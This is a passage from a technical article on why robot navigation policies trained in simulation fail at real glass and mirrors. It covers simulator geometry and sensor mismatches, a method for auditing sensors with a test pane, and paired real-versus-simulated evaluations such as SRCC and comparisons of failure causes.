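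Most mirrors hang at eye level, so the wall below them usually survives in the mesh and still blocks a robot on the floor. But a full-length mirror or a mirrored wardrobe door can open a false passage at floor level.

A collection with few mirror errors may contain few mirrors. In ScanNet, another of the three collections, only 282 of about 1,500 scenes contained a mirror. Tan and colleagues think the people scanning may have avoided mirrors.

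The evidence is less direct for HM3D, a newer collection of scanned homes that Gervet and colleagues used to test household object search in simulation. Its homes were scanned with the same Matterport camera that they used to scan a real home, so the same optical limits should apply. They ran 1,093 simulated searches in 20 of the HM3D homes. Errors in the scanned geometry caused about 60 of the modular system's searches (5.5%) to fail, mostly by leaving passages too narrow for its path planner. Gervet and colleagues do not attribute these errors to glass.

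Counting failures in simulation would probably not reveal glass panes missing from the simulator, because a hole where a glass wall should be gives the robot a shortcut and makes its search more likely to succeed.

### When visible and solid surfaces disagree

In a scanned building, the visual and collision geometry often come from the same mesh, so a glass pane missing from that mesh is missing from both. When developers add objects by hand, the two can differ.

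Habitat accepts separate files for the surfaces it draws, the surfaces it treats as solid and the navigation mesh, which maps the floor where a robot can stand. According to AI Habitat's *Using JSON Files to configure Attributes*, one setting determines whether an object has a collision shape. Another replaces that shape with the object's bounding box, the smallest box that contains it, which makes the physics much faster and more stable. The box fits a single flat pane well, but for an L-shaped glass partition with sides of 2 and 3 metres, it fills 6 square metres of floor with a solid block that the sensors cannot detect.

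The navigation mesh can differ from both what the simulator renders and what it makes solid. An example from AI Habitat describes an apartment with a basket and a fridge, but links to a navigation mesh called "empty_stage_navmesh". If the name is accurate, that mesh leaves out the furniture. A robot whose movement depends only on such a mesh would also drive through a glass door that a developer added later, even if the door had a collision shape.

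Simulators built for speed may keep another copy of the building for their sensors. Kulkarni and colleagues build a separate mesh for ray casting and move its parts to match the obstacles in the physics engine. They note that Isaac Sim offers an alternative that casts rays at a single fixed mesh shared by all the environments running in parallel. If a developer adds a pane to only some of those environments, it can block the robot there without appearing in the sensor readings. They also describe FlightGoggles and Flightmare as simulators that render realistic images but do not simulate collisions, so a robot in them can pass through every visible wall.

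Even converting a file can change the geometry. Isaac Sim 6.2.0 fixes a fault in its robot model exporter that could apply an object's scale twice when one shape served as both visual and collision geometry. The fault could turn a one-metre cube scaled down to a pane 90 cm wide and 1 cm thick into one 81 cm wide and 0.1 mm thick.

Every simulated pane falls into one of four cases:

| Pane in the simulator | Real objects that behave this way | Error to expect at real glass |
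|---|---|---|
| Sensed and solid | Plaster wall, wooden door, glass covered with an opaque film | The robot avoids the pane in simulation using a distance reading that the real sensor often fails to give. |
| Sensed but not solid | Plastic strip curtain, steam, tall grass | The robot may learn to push through surfaces that it detects. If it avoids them anyway, its tests will not reveal the fault. |
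| Solid but not sensed | Clean glass, a bar above or below the LiDAR's beam | The case resembles real glass, but the simulated pane may lack the frame and the few real returns. If the solid shape is too large, the robot gets stuck in open space. |
| Neither sensed nor solid | Open doorway | The robot plans a route through the pane and hits it. |

Real glass is solid, but LiDAR and depth cameras often fail to detect it. A simulated pane that has a collision shape but does not appear in the depth image therefore resembles real glass more closely than a carefully modelled pane that registers as a wall. The undetected pane is a poor match for sensors that do detect glass, such as ultrasound or a LiDAR facing the pane squarely.

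A pane needs a separate classification for each sensor the policy uses, because it can belong to different cases for different sensors. In Isaac Sim, for example, an unlabelled pane might appear transparent in the colour image but solid in the LiDAR scan.

### Auditing the simulator with a test pane

An audit starts with someone walking the robot's routes in the building where it will work and listing every glass door, partition, low window, balustrade and mirror. For each one, they record the size, the height of the lower edge, any frame or stickers, the distance to whatever is behind it, and the directions from which the robot will approach. Sliding doors need two entries, one for when they are open and one for when they are closed.

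If the simulator contains a copy of the building, an engineer then looks up each item on the list and assigns it to one of the four cases. A quick way to do this in Habitat is to compare the depth image with the result of casting a ray. AI Habitat's *habitat.sims.habitat_simulator.habitat_simulator.HabitatSim class* describes a function that, if physics is switched on, sends a ray into the solid part of the scene and returns what it hits. Suppose the pane should be 1.5 metres away, with a wall at 4 metres. If the depth image gives 1.5 metres but the ray travels 4, the pane is sensed but not solid. If the depth image gives 4 metres but the ray stops at 1.5, the pane is solid but not sensed. The engineer has to check the navigation mesh separately.

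Next, the engineer places a test pane in an empty simulated room, again 1.5 metres from the sensor and 4 metres from a textured wall. As controls, the engineer repeats the measurements with an opaque board in place of the pane, and then with nothing there. If the pane gives the same readings as the board at every angle, the sensor model treats glass as opaque. If the readings match those taken with nothing there, the sensor model ignores the pane. Any other pattern suggests that the simulator models the material, and a comparison with real glass will show how well.

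The engineer turns the pane about its vertical centre line instead of moving the robot, so that the central beam's distances stay at 1.5 and 4 metres. Useful angles are 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 degrees from the perpendicular. Most are close to zero because a real LiDAR stops detecting clean glass within a few degrees. At each angle, the engineer takes about 100 readings from every simulated sensor and records what share fall at the pane, fall beyond it or are missing. An average would be misleading because if half the readings are 1.5 metres and half are 4, it would be 2.75 metres, where there is nothing.

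In Isaac Sim, it also helps to check that the LiDAR has detected the right material. *Isaac sim 6.0 What are the functions of the RTX Sensor?*, a more recent forum thread, recommends checking the material ID and intensity of each return as well as the positions of the points. The LiDAR doesn't output this extra data by default. NVIDIA also warns of a known fault that occurs when a LiDAR and a radar in the same scene are set to output different amounts of extra data. The sensor connected last determines the amount for both, so the LiDAR can silently lose some of its data.

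After checking the sensor readings, the engineer has the simulated robot drive at the pane at several speeds and from several starting distances. Each time, the engineer logs whether the robot stopped, whether the simulator counted a collision, whether the reward changed and whether the run ended. The robot's position alone is not enough to tell whether it hit the pane, because some simulators let a robot slide along a surface it has hit.

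The starting distance matters for robots that move in jumps. If a robot's centre starts 19 cm from the pane and the robot jumps 25 cm, its centre ends up 6 cm beyond the glass. Physics engines commonly separate overlapping objects by the shortest route, which here pushes the robot out on the far side.

The last step compares the simulated readings with real ones, without driving the robot. The robot stands in front of a real pane on a stand, or a real door, while someone records the same shares at the same angles. If the door is fixed, the robot has to turn instead, which lengthens the path of each beam. At 60 degrees, a beam travels 3 metres to a pane that is 1.5 metres away and 8 metres to a wall that is 4 metres away. Many robots discard readings that long. Gervet and colleagues, for instance, dropped every depth value beyond 4 metres, so their robot would have had a missing reading for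 the wall instead of 8 metres. The simulated readings have to go through the same filters and cut-offs as the real ones, or a difference in software will look like an error in the sensor model.

Suppose that at five degrees all the simulated LiDAR readings fall at the pane, but only 3% of the real ones do. That 97-point difference shows which simulated sensor is wrong and at what angle, before anyone trains a policy. The simulated half of the audit is worth repeating after every simulator upgrade, since settings that worked in the previous version can have no effect in the new one.

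## Working out what a policy learns when glass is never in its training

A policy receives only sensor readings, so its behaviour at a glass door depends on which states of the world produced the same readings in training. Training optimizes the policy under the simulator's observation model, O_sim(o|s), which gives the probability of a reading o in a state s. The real robot's readings follow O_real(o|s) instead.

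Suppose the depth camera returns 4 metres straight ahead. Under O_sim, this reading comes only from open floor ending at a wall. Under O_real, it can also come from a glass pane at 1.5 metres with the wall behind it, in which case the robot should stop. The policy learned its response to this reading only from the open-floor case.

What matters is p, the chance that a pane is in the way given the reading. By Bayes' rule,

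p = P(pane | o) = P(o | pane) × P(pane) / P(o)

A simulator can make p zero in two ways. If none of its buildings contains glass, P(pane) is zero. If it contains panes but its sensors measure them as walls, a pane at 1.5 metres always reads 1.5 metres, so P(o | pane) is zero for a reading of 4 metres. A policy trained in the second kind of simulator stops at every simulated glass door, but neither policy can learn from its training that a clear reading may come from a pane.

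Overall measures of the sim-to-real gap can miss this. Aljalbout and colleagues define the perception gap as an average over the states that the real robot encounters. Suppose the difference between O_sim and O_real, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.02 in ordinary places and 1 at glass panes, and panes make up 1% of states. The average is then only about 0.03, although the simulator is completely wrong at glass.

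### Why a larger collision penalty does not help

An obvious remedy is to penalize collisions more heavily. Suppose that driving on earns g more reward than slowing down, that hitting a hidden obstacle costs c, and that slowing down prevents the collision. The policy should slow down when

p × c > g

With an invented g of 0.5, the expected cost of driving on works out as follows:

| Chance of a hidden pane in training | c = 10 | c = 100 | c = 10,000 |
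|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0: drive on | 0: drive on | 0: drive on |
| 2% | 0.2: drive on | 2: slow down | 200: slow down |

When p is zero, no finite penalty changes the decision. Once the simulator contains hidden panes, the size of the penalty matters a good deal. In the second row, for example, a policy trained with the right share of panes but a penalty of 10 would still drive on.

The network does not calculate p, but training has much the same effect because it adjusts the network according to the rewards that followed each reading. If the simulated robot never hits anything after a clear reading, the rewards that follow clear readings never include the collision penalty. A larger penalty mainly makes the policy keep the robot farther from obstacles it can detect, and the robot may then avoid narrow doorways. In practice p may be slightly above zero, since a simulated robot can also clip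 things outside its camera's view. A very large penalty could then make the robot slower everywhere, but no more careful at glass than in an open corridor.

Training in a real building doesn't fix this if the penalty depends on the depth reading. In *NAVREN-RL* (2018), a drone learning in a real environment counts as "virtually crashed" when its depth map shows an obstacle closer than a set distance, so a glass pane missing from the map would trigger no penalty.

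Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, tested how much exposure to hidden obstacles matters. They trained two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with the same rewards and the same collision penalty. One trained with every obstacle on its map, the other with half of the obstacles missing from the map but still solid. The researchers then tested both in simulation, along with a conventional planner, and hid more and more of the obstacles. These are the success rates:

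| Obstacles on the map | Trained with all visible | Trained with half visible | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 92.0% | 61% |
| 0% | 33.3% | 84.0% | 53% |

The first policy could have detected its collisions, because it received joint torques and accelerations and had a memory, but its training had never required it to use them for that. With all obstacles hidden, it averaged 48.3 body collisions per run, counted every tenth of a second, compared with 4.6 for the second policy. The experiment changed p but not c, so it shows the value of exposure but does not test the effect of a larger penalty.

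The second policy learned to touch a hidden obstacle and then sidestep, because nothing in its readings revealed the obstacle before contact. It did the same on the real robot. *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (2021) describes a similar response to objects that vision can miss, including transparent panels. The robot detects the collision, marks the obstacle on its map and plans a new route. It still hits as many obstacles as it would without this response, but it can find a way round them. Those collisions may be acceptable for a slow robot with a padded front, but much less so for a fast or heavy one.

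### How the errors add up

Even a small p matters over a working day. In an invented building, 2% of the directions that appear clear contain glass, and the robot makes 50 independent choices among such directions. The chance that it picks glass at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%. The other 36% of the time, the robot gets through all 50 choices without an error, and its operator may conclude that it handles glass. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, one bad outcome proves that a policy has a blind spot, but many safe outcomes do not rule one out.

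Real choices are rarely independent. A delivery robot may pass the same 10 openings five times each, and if it responds the same way every time, it has made only 10 independent choices. The chance of at least one error falls to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. The expected number of errors over the 50 passes is still one, because a robot that fails at an opening fails there all five times.

Glass also clusters by building. Suppose nine buildings in ten have none, and in the tenth 20% of apparently clear directions contain glass. The average is still 2%, but a robot sent to a random building now has only about a 10% chance of making at least one error in 50 choices. In a building with glass, an error is almost certain. A success rate averaged over many buildings therefore poorly predicts how the robot will perform in an office with glass partitions.

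A robot that has hit glass once may not avoid hitting it again. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a guessing game in which a program has to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess and continuing until it is right. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm produced a policy that, when wrong about a new picture, repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Trying the other answers in turn would have scored better on new pictures, but it had no advantage in training because the policy had already learned the answers to the training pictures. The robot pressed against the pane in the earlier example has a similar problem. Its camera now returns 2.5 metres to the wall, which in training meant open floor, so the policy is likely to drive forward again.

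### What the robot does at each kind of reading

An engineer can predict the robot's behaviour by finding the simulated situation that would have produced the same reading as the real sensor, then working out which action earned the most reward there.

| Reading at the pane or mirror | Matching situation in training | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wall behind the glass | Open floor up to a wall | Proceeds |
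| Missing, stored as maximum range | Open floor with nothing in range | Proceeds |
| Missing, stored as zero | Obstacle touching the sensor, if training had any such reading | Stops or turns away |
| Phantom room in a mirror | Doorway or alcove | Tries to enter |

The first prediction has the most direct support. Chua and colleagues found that in the two trials in which Spot headed for a glass wall between a hallway and an office, the depth camera had not registered the wall. The search policy chose a destination inside the office, and the planner drew a path through the glass. Spot's own collision detection did not react either, so an operator ended each trial before the robot reached the wall. *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025) reports the same pattern in a drone using a standard mapping and planning system. The glass door left a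 hole in the map, and the drone planned its fastest route through it. The researchers did not let the drone fly that route. Neither planner had learned obstacle avoidance in a simulator, so the prediction also holds for conventional software that treats a clear reading as free space.

A missing reading stored as maximum range leads to the same result. The prediction is less certain for missing readings stored as zero. If the simulator never produced a zero, training did not determine the response, and the engineer has to guess that the network responds to zero as it does to the shortest distances it encountered. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests what may happen. A simulated drone trained on clean depth images crossed an empty room in 99.95% of its flights, but in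 only 0.28% when square patches of invalid depth covered half of each image. In 72% of the flights with patches, the drone ran out of time without hitting anything, and in 27% it crashed. The timeouts would be expected if the patches looked like nearby obstacles, though that depends on the value stored in them. In a room with 20 obstacles, the crashes rose to 53%, so a robot that loses its depth readings does not reliably stop. The experiment also differs from real glass because the patches appeared at random positions, whereas a pane leaves one connected gap.

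Treating gaps as obstacles also has a drawback. Jin and colleagues' policy always avoided areas that the map marked as blocked, and they note that false obstacles can keep it from its target. A robot that reads zeros at a glass wall beside its route may avoid a clear corridor.

The phantom room in a mirror attracts a robot, especially one searching a building, because it counts as unexplored space and may contain a reflection of the object the robot is looking for. The robot's own reflection gives some protection, since the policy can treat it as an obstacle. But the reflection appears twice as far from the sensor as the mirror is, so a policy that stops the robot 0.6 metres from obstacles would stop it with its sensor 0.3 metres from the mirror. That may not be enough if the robot's body extends far in front of the sensor. If the robot approaches at an angle, its reflection lies off to one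 side and may not stop it.

A LiDAR's return from glass depends heavily on the angle, so the same policy may brake when the robot approaches the glass from one direction but not from another. A single successful stop is therefore poor evidence that the policy has learned anything about glass.

### Whether a colour camera would help

The argument so far assumes that a glass pane and an open doorway give the policy identical readings. That assumption is weaker with a colour camera, because frames, handles and reflections are often visible differences between the two. There is evidence that a policy can use such cues.

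Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, crashed a small drone into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. Its accelerometer detected each crash, and the researchers labelled the last images before it as places not to fly straight ahead. A network trained on these images flew an average of 27.9 metres before a collision in a corridor with transparent doors that it had not encountered in training. A method that estimated depth from the same kind of single camera image averaged 3.1 metres, and people who flew the drone by its camera image averaged 84 metres. The network beat the depth method at all six test sites, by a factor of nine at the glass doors and less than five everywhere else. With five runs per site, the larger advantage at the glass doors is suggestive at best. The network also learned from real crashes, in which the glass, its appearance and the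 consequence of hitting it were all present.

Simulation can also teach a policy to use colour. In *GaussGym* (Escontrela, Kerr and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot lost reward whenever it stepped on a yellow patch of floor. The policy with colour images avoided the patch, while a policy with only depth walked across it. The policy with colour could learn to avoid the patch because it could see the patch and lost reward for stepping on it. A simulated door frame with no pane is also visible, but there is no penalty for walking through it.

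Policies trained on simulated colour images can also work well on real robots. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely in Habitat. It succeeded in 75% of 63 real runs, against 44% for the same network trained on real recordings. The simulated version had ten times as much data, and with equal amounts it succeeded in only 22%. This result does not show that the policy avoids glass. It learned by imitating a program that follows the shortest path through the simulator's geometry. If a scanned home has an empty frame where a glass door should be, that path may run straight through it, and the policy then learns to keep going when the image shows a door frame. The training program also blocked any action by the policy that would have caused a collision, so the data contained no crashes. *Learning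 from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) reports fewer collisions in simulation when a policy learns from recorded collisions as well as successes, although the two methods compared also used different learning algorithms. Recorded collisions would help a policy avoid glass only if some of them involved glass.

For a colour camera to help at glass doors, a solid pane and a cost for hitting it are not enough. Training would also have to contain:

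- panes that look realistic in the colour image, with varied frames, handles, stickers, reflections and lighting;
- depth readings that fail at those panes as the real sensor's do, including wrong distances that look valid;
- open doorways with the same frames, or the policy may learn to avoid every frame.

If simulated depth is always right at glass, the policy can do well without the camera and may ignore it, as the one at NAVER LABS Europe did. Sawant and colleagues partly addressed this by corrupting the depth images in training while leaving the greyscale images intact. Their policy still crossed the empty room in 86% of flights with half the depth image invalid, though with clean depth it did worse than the depth-only policy, at 91%. The two policies also differed in their inputs and in how they compressed the images, so corrupted training data may explain only part of the difference.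 On a real drone, the policy reached its goal in all seven obstacle layouts with about a quarter of the depth image degraded, but the obstacles were panels and no test involved glass. Invalid patches teach a policy to rely on the greyscale image where depth is missing, but when a depth camera reads through a pane, the depth looks normal, and the policy has to learn to distrust it based on what the greyscale image shows.

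Some panes won't show up in the colour camera's image either, such as a clean, frameless one in front of a bright street. For these, training can at most teach the policy how often such openings turn out to be glass. Whether the policy then slows down for all of them depends on the penalty.

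## Running the same tests in a real room and in its simulated copy

The predictions so far about how a policy behaves at glass come from reasoning about its training, so they need checking on a real robot. In a paired test, researchers scan a room, use the scan to build a simulated replica, and run the same policies in both, with the same starting points and goals. Any difference in the results then comes from the simulator, the scan, the setup or chance.

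### Setting up the pair

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot about 60 cm tall with a depth camera, in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres. They arranged cardboard boxes in three layouts of increasing difficulty. To build the simulated replicas, they scanned each layout with a Matterport camera from about seven positions, which took around ten minutes. The robot drove a circuit of five waypoints, and each leg counted as one run. They tested nine policies three times on each leg in each layout, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and another 405 in simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

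Much of the work went into making the simulated and real tests match. One program controlled both robots, and changing a single line switched it from the simulator to the LoCoBot. The simulated robot had the real one's width, height and camera angle. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal, so the researchers had to know the real robot's position more precisely than that. Position estimates from its wheel and motion sensors were off by about 40 cm on average, so the researchers added a LiDAR, which cut the error to 7 cm. The LiDAR might work less well in a room with glass walls, because it would miss some of the surfaces it uses to find the robot's position.

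Each test needs repeating because a real robot told to drive 25 cm never drives exactly 25 cm. Two runs from the same start can end differently, so one real run and one simulated run are not enough to tell a simulator error from chance.

A useful comparison requires the simulation to match the real robot's software as well as the room. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) reproduces four layouts from a real research centre, with 300 simulated runs per layout and policy. In one layout, the goal was far away and out of sight. The real robot had a route planner for such cases but the simulated one did not, and no policy reached the goal in simulation. The simulation also did not measure protective stops, in which a robot's safety system halts it. At a glass door, such a stop might be the only sign that the real robot had been about to hit something, and there would be no simulation data to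 compare it with.

### What SRCC measures

Kadian and colleagues summarize a paired test with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²)

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation, with one data point per policy. A value near 1 means policies that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. A value near 0 means simulated scores don't help choose between policies.

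SRCC can be high even when simulated and real scores differ widely. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated runs but only 50%, 40% and 30% of real ones, the SRCC is exactly 1. *DREAM* (2026) reports a milder case with a robot arm. Over three policies, the correlation was 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on the other, although simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. Three policies are also very few. Even if simulated and real success were unrelated, three policies would give a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time.

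Some newer studies also report the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes as the average worst ranking error. For each policy, the metric finds the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that simulation ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these gaps over all policies. In *DREAM* it was zero on both tasks, so simulation ranked the three policies correctly.

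Neither measure looks at individual runs, and for tracing collisions this is a serious gap. Suppose one policy makes the same ten runs in a room and in its replica:

| | Succeeds on the robot | Fails on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in the replica | 6 | 2 |
| Fails in the replica | 2 | 0 |

The success rate was 80% in both the real room and its replica, but the two runs that failed in the real room succeeded in the replica. The robot might have got stuck in a badly scanned passage in the two simulated failures and driven into a glass door in the two real ones. The results matched in six of the ten runs, or 60%, slightly below the 68% expected if the two sets of results were unrelated (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The correlation between the real and simulated results was −0.25.

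An agreement rate between real and simulated tests is hard to interpret without the success rates. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) replayed 100 recorded movements of a real robot arm in a replica, and about 90% gave a consistent result. That would be impressive if half the real attempts had failed, but if 95% had succeeded in both places, chance alone would produce about 90% agreement.

### Policies that slid along walls

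Each of the nine policies in the LoCoBot experiment had trained for 500 million steps in 72 scanned buildings, learning to drive to a given point. Kadian and colleagues first tested them in the replica under essentially the same settings as a 2019 public competition in Habitat. All but one reached nearly every goal. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the SRCC for success was only 0.18.

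They also scored the efficiency of each route using SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed run scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. The SRCC for SPL was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

Part of the trouble came from Habitat's handling of collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall and kept going, whereas the real LoCoBot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Some policies had learned to steer into walls and slide around corners. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed through a wall, so a sliding robot could seem to take a route shorter than the shortest possible one.

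Switching off sliding in the replica raised the SRCC for success from 0.18 to 0.844 and the SRCC for SPL from 0.603 to 0.875. The number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The initial SRCC for success was low partly because the simulated test had become too easy. When almost every policy scores close to 100% in simulation, there is little variation to correlate with real-world results.

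This fault appeared among boxes and walls that all the robot's sensors could detect. A robot that scrapes along a glass partition may therefore be doing what it learned to do at plaster walls, in which case better depth readings would not fix the problem.

The 0.844 is probably a little too high, because Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and reported the best one for the same nine policies in the same room. Nine policies are also too few for a precise figure. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. They chose cardboard boxes because the camera and the LiDAR could both detect them easily, so the result does not show that the simulator would predict anything about glass. In a side experiment, deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned mesh cut the SRCC by 23%, which suggests that holes in the geometry can make a simulator much worse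 at predicting real results.

### Separating sliding from actuation noise

Kadian and colleagues varied two settings in the replica, sliding and actuation noise, which is random error in how far the robot moves or turns. The settings that gave SRCCs of 0.18 and 0.844 both had zero actuation noise and differed only in sliding, so the whole rise came from changing the sliding setting. Adding noise to the test did not raise the SRCC further. The researchers suspect their noise model, which came from earlier measurements, did not match their robot.

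In training, the two settings changed together. The policies that trained with sliding had no noise, and those that trained without sliding had either half or full noise. These are their SPL scores:

| Input | Training | On the robot | Replica, sliding on | Replica, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | Sliding, no noise | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth camera | No sliding, half noise | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
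| Depth camera | No sliding, full noise | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Depth estimated from colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Depth estimated from colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour camera | Sliding, no noise | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Colour camera | No sliding, half noise | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
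| Colour camera | No sliding, full noise | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

No policy trained with both sliding and noise switched off, so the table cannot show how sliding or noise alone affected training. With the colour camera, the policy that trained with sliding performed best of the three on the real robot, which suggests that sliding in training does not always do harm.

Among the policies trained without sliding, those trained with full noise did better on the robot than those trained with half noise, by 0.11 to 0.15 for all three inputs. Gervet and colleagues later left actuation noise out of their training because, they wrote, Kadian and colleagues had found that it hurt real-world performance. The comparison between half and full noise suggests the opposite. Kadian and colleagues did find that noise in the *test* made the replica a worse predictor.

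It is less clear how much of the gain from sliding came from policies learning to exploit it. Turning sliding off in the replica lowered the scores of the three policies that had trained with it by 0.20 on average, but it also lowered the scores of the six that had trained without it by 0.13. Those six presumably benefited from sliding because a robot that clips a corner slides past it instead of getting stuck. The 0.20 average also depends on one policy, which fell from 0.80 to 0.44. A separate test in other simulated buildings gives better evidence of learned exploitation, because the policies that trained with sliding fell by 0.27 on average and the others by 0.17.

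### Three systems in six homes

The home study by Gervet and colleagues also included a paired test. The searches in the six homes, made with a lightweight wheeled robot called Stretch, took 45 hours. Besides the modular system and the end-to-end policy, they tested a classical system, which differed from the modular one only in that it always explored the nearest unexplored area instead of using a trained exploration policy. The classical system succeeded in 78% of searches in the simulated benchmark and 80% in the homes.

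They then scanned one of the homes and repeated ten searches in its replica. They used this home to choose between four versions of the end-to-end policy:

| System | Simulated benchmark | Replica | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, original version | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end, with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| Same, with object recognition trained on real photographs | 61% | 60% | 10% |
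| Same, without the final reinforcement learning | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

Success rates in the replica were almost the same as on the benchmark, so this home was not unusually hard. The rates changed between the replica and the real home. For the end-to-end policies, every modification that lowered the simulated score either left the real score unchanged or raised it.

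The SRCC, as Kadian and colleagues define it, is −0.91 over the four end-to-end policies and +0.41 when the modular and classical systems are included. Both calculations use the same home, scan and simulator, so the SRCC depends on the policies tested as well as the simulator. It also depends on the choice of tasks. *X2Real* (2026), which copied a real test booth for robot arms, found a correlation of 0.96 on general handling tasks but 0.74 over all tasks.

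The headline fall from 77% to 23% compares two different end-to-end versions in the table. The 77% is the first version's success rate in simulation, and the 23% is the fourth version's in the real home. The fourth version's own fall was 25 points, not 54. Gervet and colleagues repeat the 77% in a 2023 article about the study, after its publication in *Science Robotics*. The conclusion that end-to-end policies transferred badly still holds, and the first version's success rate in the real home was even lower than 23%.

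The modular system's rise from 81% in simulation to 90% in reality also needs careful interpretation. The benchmark originally scored 67% of the simulated searches as successes. Gervet and colleagues checked the failures by hand and raised the figure to 81% by counting 157 searches in which the robot had reached an unlabelled object of the right kind. The step limit, however, favoured the simulated robot, which had 500 steps to find its object while the real one had 200.

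They also report an SRCC for each system, calculated over its ten paired searches. These figures cannot all be Pearson correlations, because the original end-to-end policy has a value of 0.20 even though it failed every real search, and a correlation is undefined when one of the two results never varies. The 0.20 matches the share of searches that ended the same way in both places, since the policy also failed two of the ten in the replica. If the modular system's 0.70 means the same thing, it failed one search in reality and two different ones in the replica. That fits their explanation that the systems failed different searches in simulation and in reality. Unrelated results with success rates of 80% and 90% would agree 74% of the time, so on this reading the replica did not help predict which search the modular system would fail.

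The list of individual searches suggests why. Only one of the six homes has success rates that match those in the table for the real home. In that home, the modular and classical systems each failed only once, both times because of a reflection in a television. In the replica, the modular system's two failures came from errors in recognizing objects.

### Comparing causes of failure

A paired test is most useful when someone records why each run failed. For the modular system, the causes of failure in real homes and in simulation barely overlapped. In the six homes, it failed five times because of depth errors and once because a search ran out of time. In the simulated benchmark, 54% of its failures came from object recognition, 30% from passages that the scan had made too narrow and 16% from poor exploration. Most of the simulated failures came from flaws in the scans, including imperfect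 surfaces that made objects hard to recognize.

Gervet and colleagues group mirrors and televisions together as sources of depth errors, but their list of searches gives more specific causes. Two of the modular system's five depth failures came from television reflections, and the other three came from depth noise. The mirror failure occurred with the classical system, which collided 37 times in 126 steps while looking for a toilet. Depth errors could make the robot miss real obstacles or map ones that did not exist. In the paper's example of a mirror error, the reflection put a second bed on the map where there should have been a wall. In its television example, the reflected distance exceeded the camera's cut-off and the television never appeared on the map. Depth noise could also make an open door appear blocked on the map when the robot approached it at an angle.

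Training with simulated depth noise did not solve this. When Gervet and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy with Habitat's noise model, the policy did worse on the real robot. They took this as a sign that the noise model did not match their camera.

Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, provide a case in which the success rates are nearly equal. Their robot finds a room in a large building by reading signs and asking people for directions. It succeeded in 7 of 12 real trials (58%) and 8 of 14 simulated ones (57%). For each failure, they listed up to three contributing causes:

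| Cause | Share in real trials | Share in simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection, such as a poster taken for a sign | 33% | 21% |
| Missed detection | 27% | 21% |
| Reasoning error | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong directions from a person | 13% | 0% |
| Error in mapping or locating the robot | 7% | 14% |
| Path planning or control | 0% | 29% |

Anyone working from the simulated results would start with the path planner, which contributed to none of the real failures. However, the real trials took place in two university buildings and the simulated ones in an invented hospital with narrow hallways, so the buildings may explain some of the difference. There were also only five real failures and six simulated ones, and the shares given for the simulated failures add up to only 93%.

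The total variation distance measures such differences. It is the share of failures that would have to move to another category to make the two lists match, so 0 means identical lists and 1 means no overlap. The distance is 0.84 for the modular system in the home study and about 0.4 for Chandaka and colleagues, after scaling their simulated shares up to 100%. *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which tests a robot arm and its simulated replica, reports 0.07 for objects that had appeared in training. Most failures there were placement errors, 69% in reality and 62% in simulation. But the real and simulated tests used two policies with different training data, so the agreement can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

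The distance depends heavily on the failure categories. If depth errors and object recognition errors both counted as "perception", the distance for the modular system would drop from 0.84 to 0.30 with no change to the robot or the simulator. Similarly, recording glass failures only as "perception error" could make a replica without any glass look accurate. Tests with glass therefore need narrower categories, such as a reading through glass, a missing reading, a phantom room in a mirror, or contact with an obstacle that the sensors had detected correctly.

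### When the scan leaves out the glass

A paired test depends on the replica containing what is in the room, but a fresh scan can miss a glass door just as the training scans can. A policy that learned to drive through empty door frames will then do well in the replica, as it did in training.

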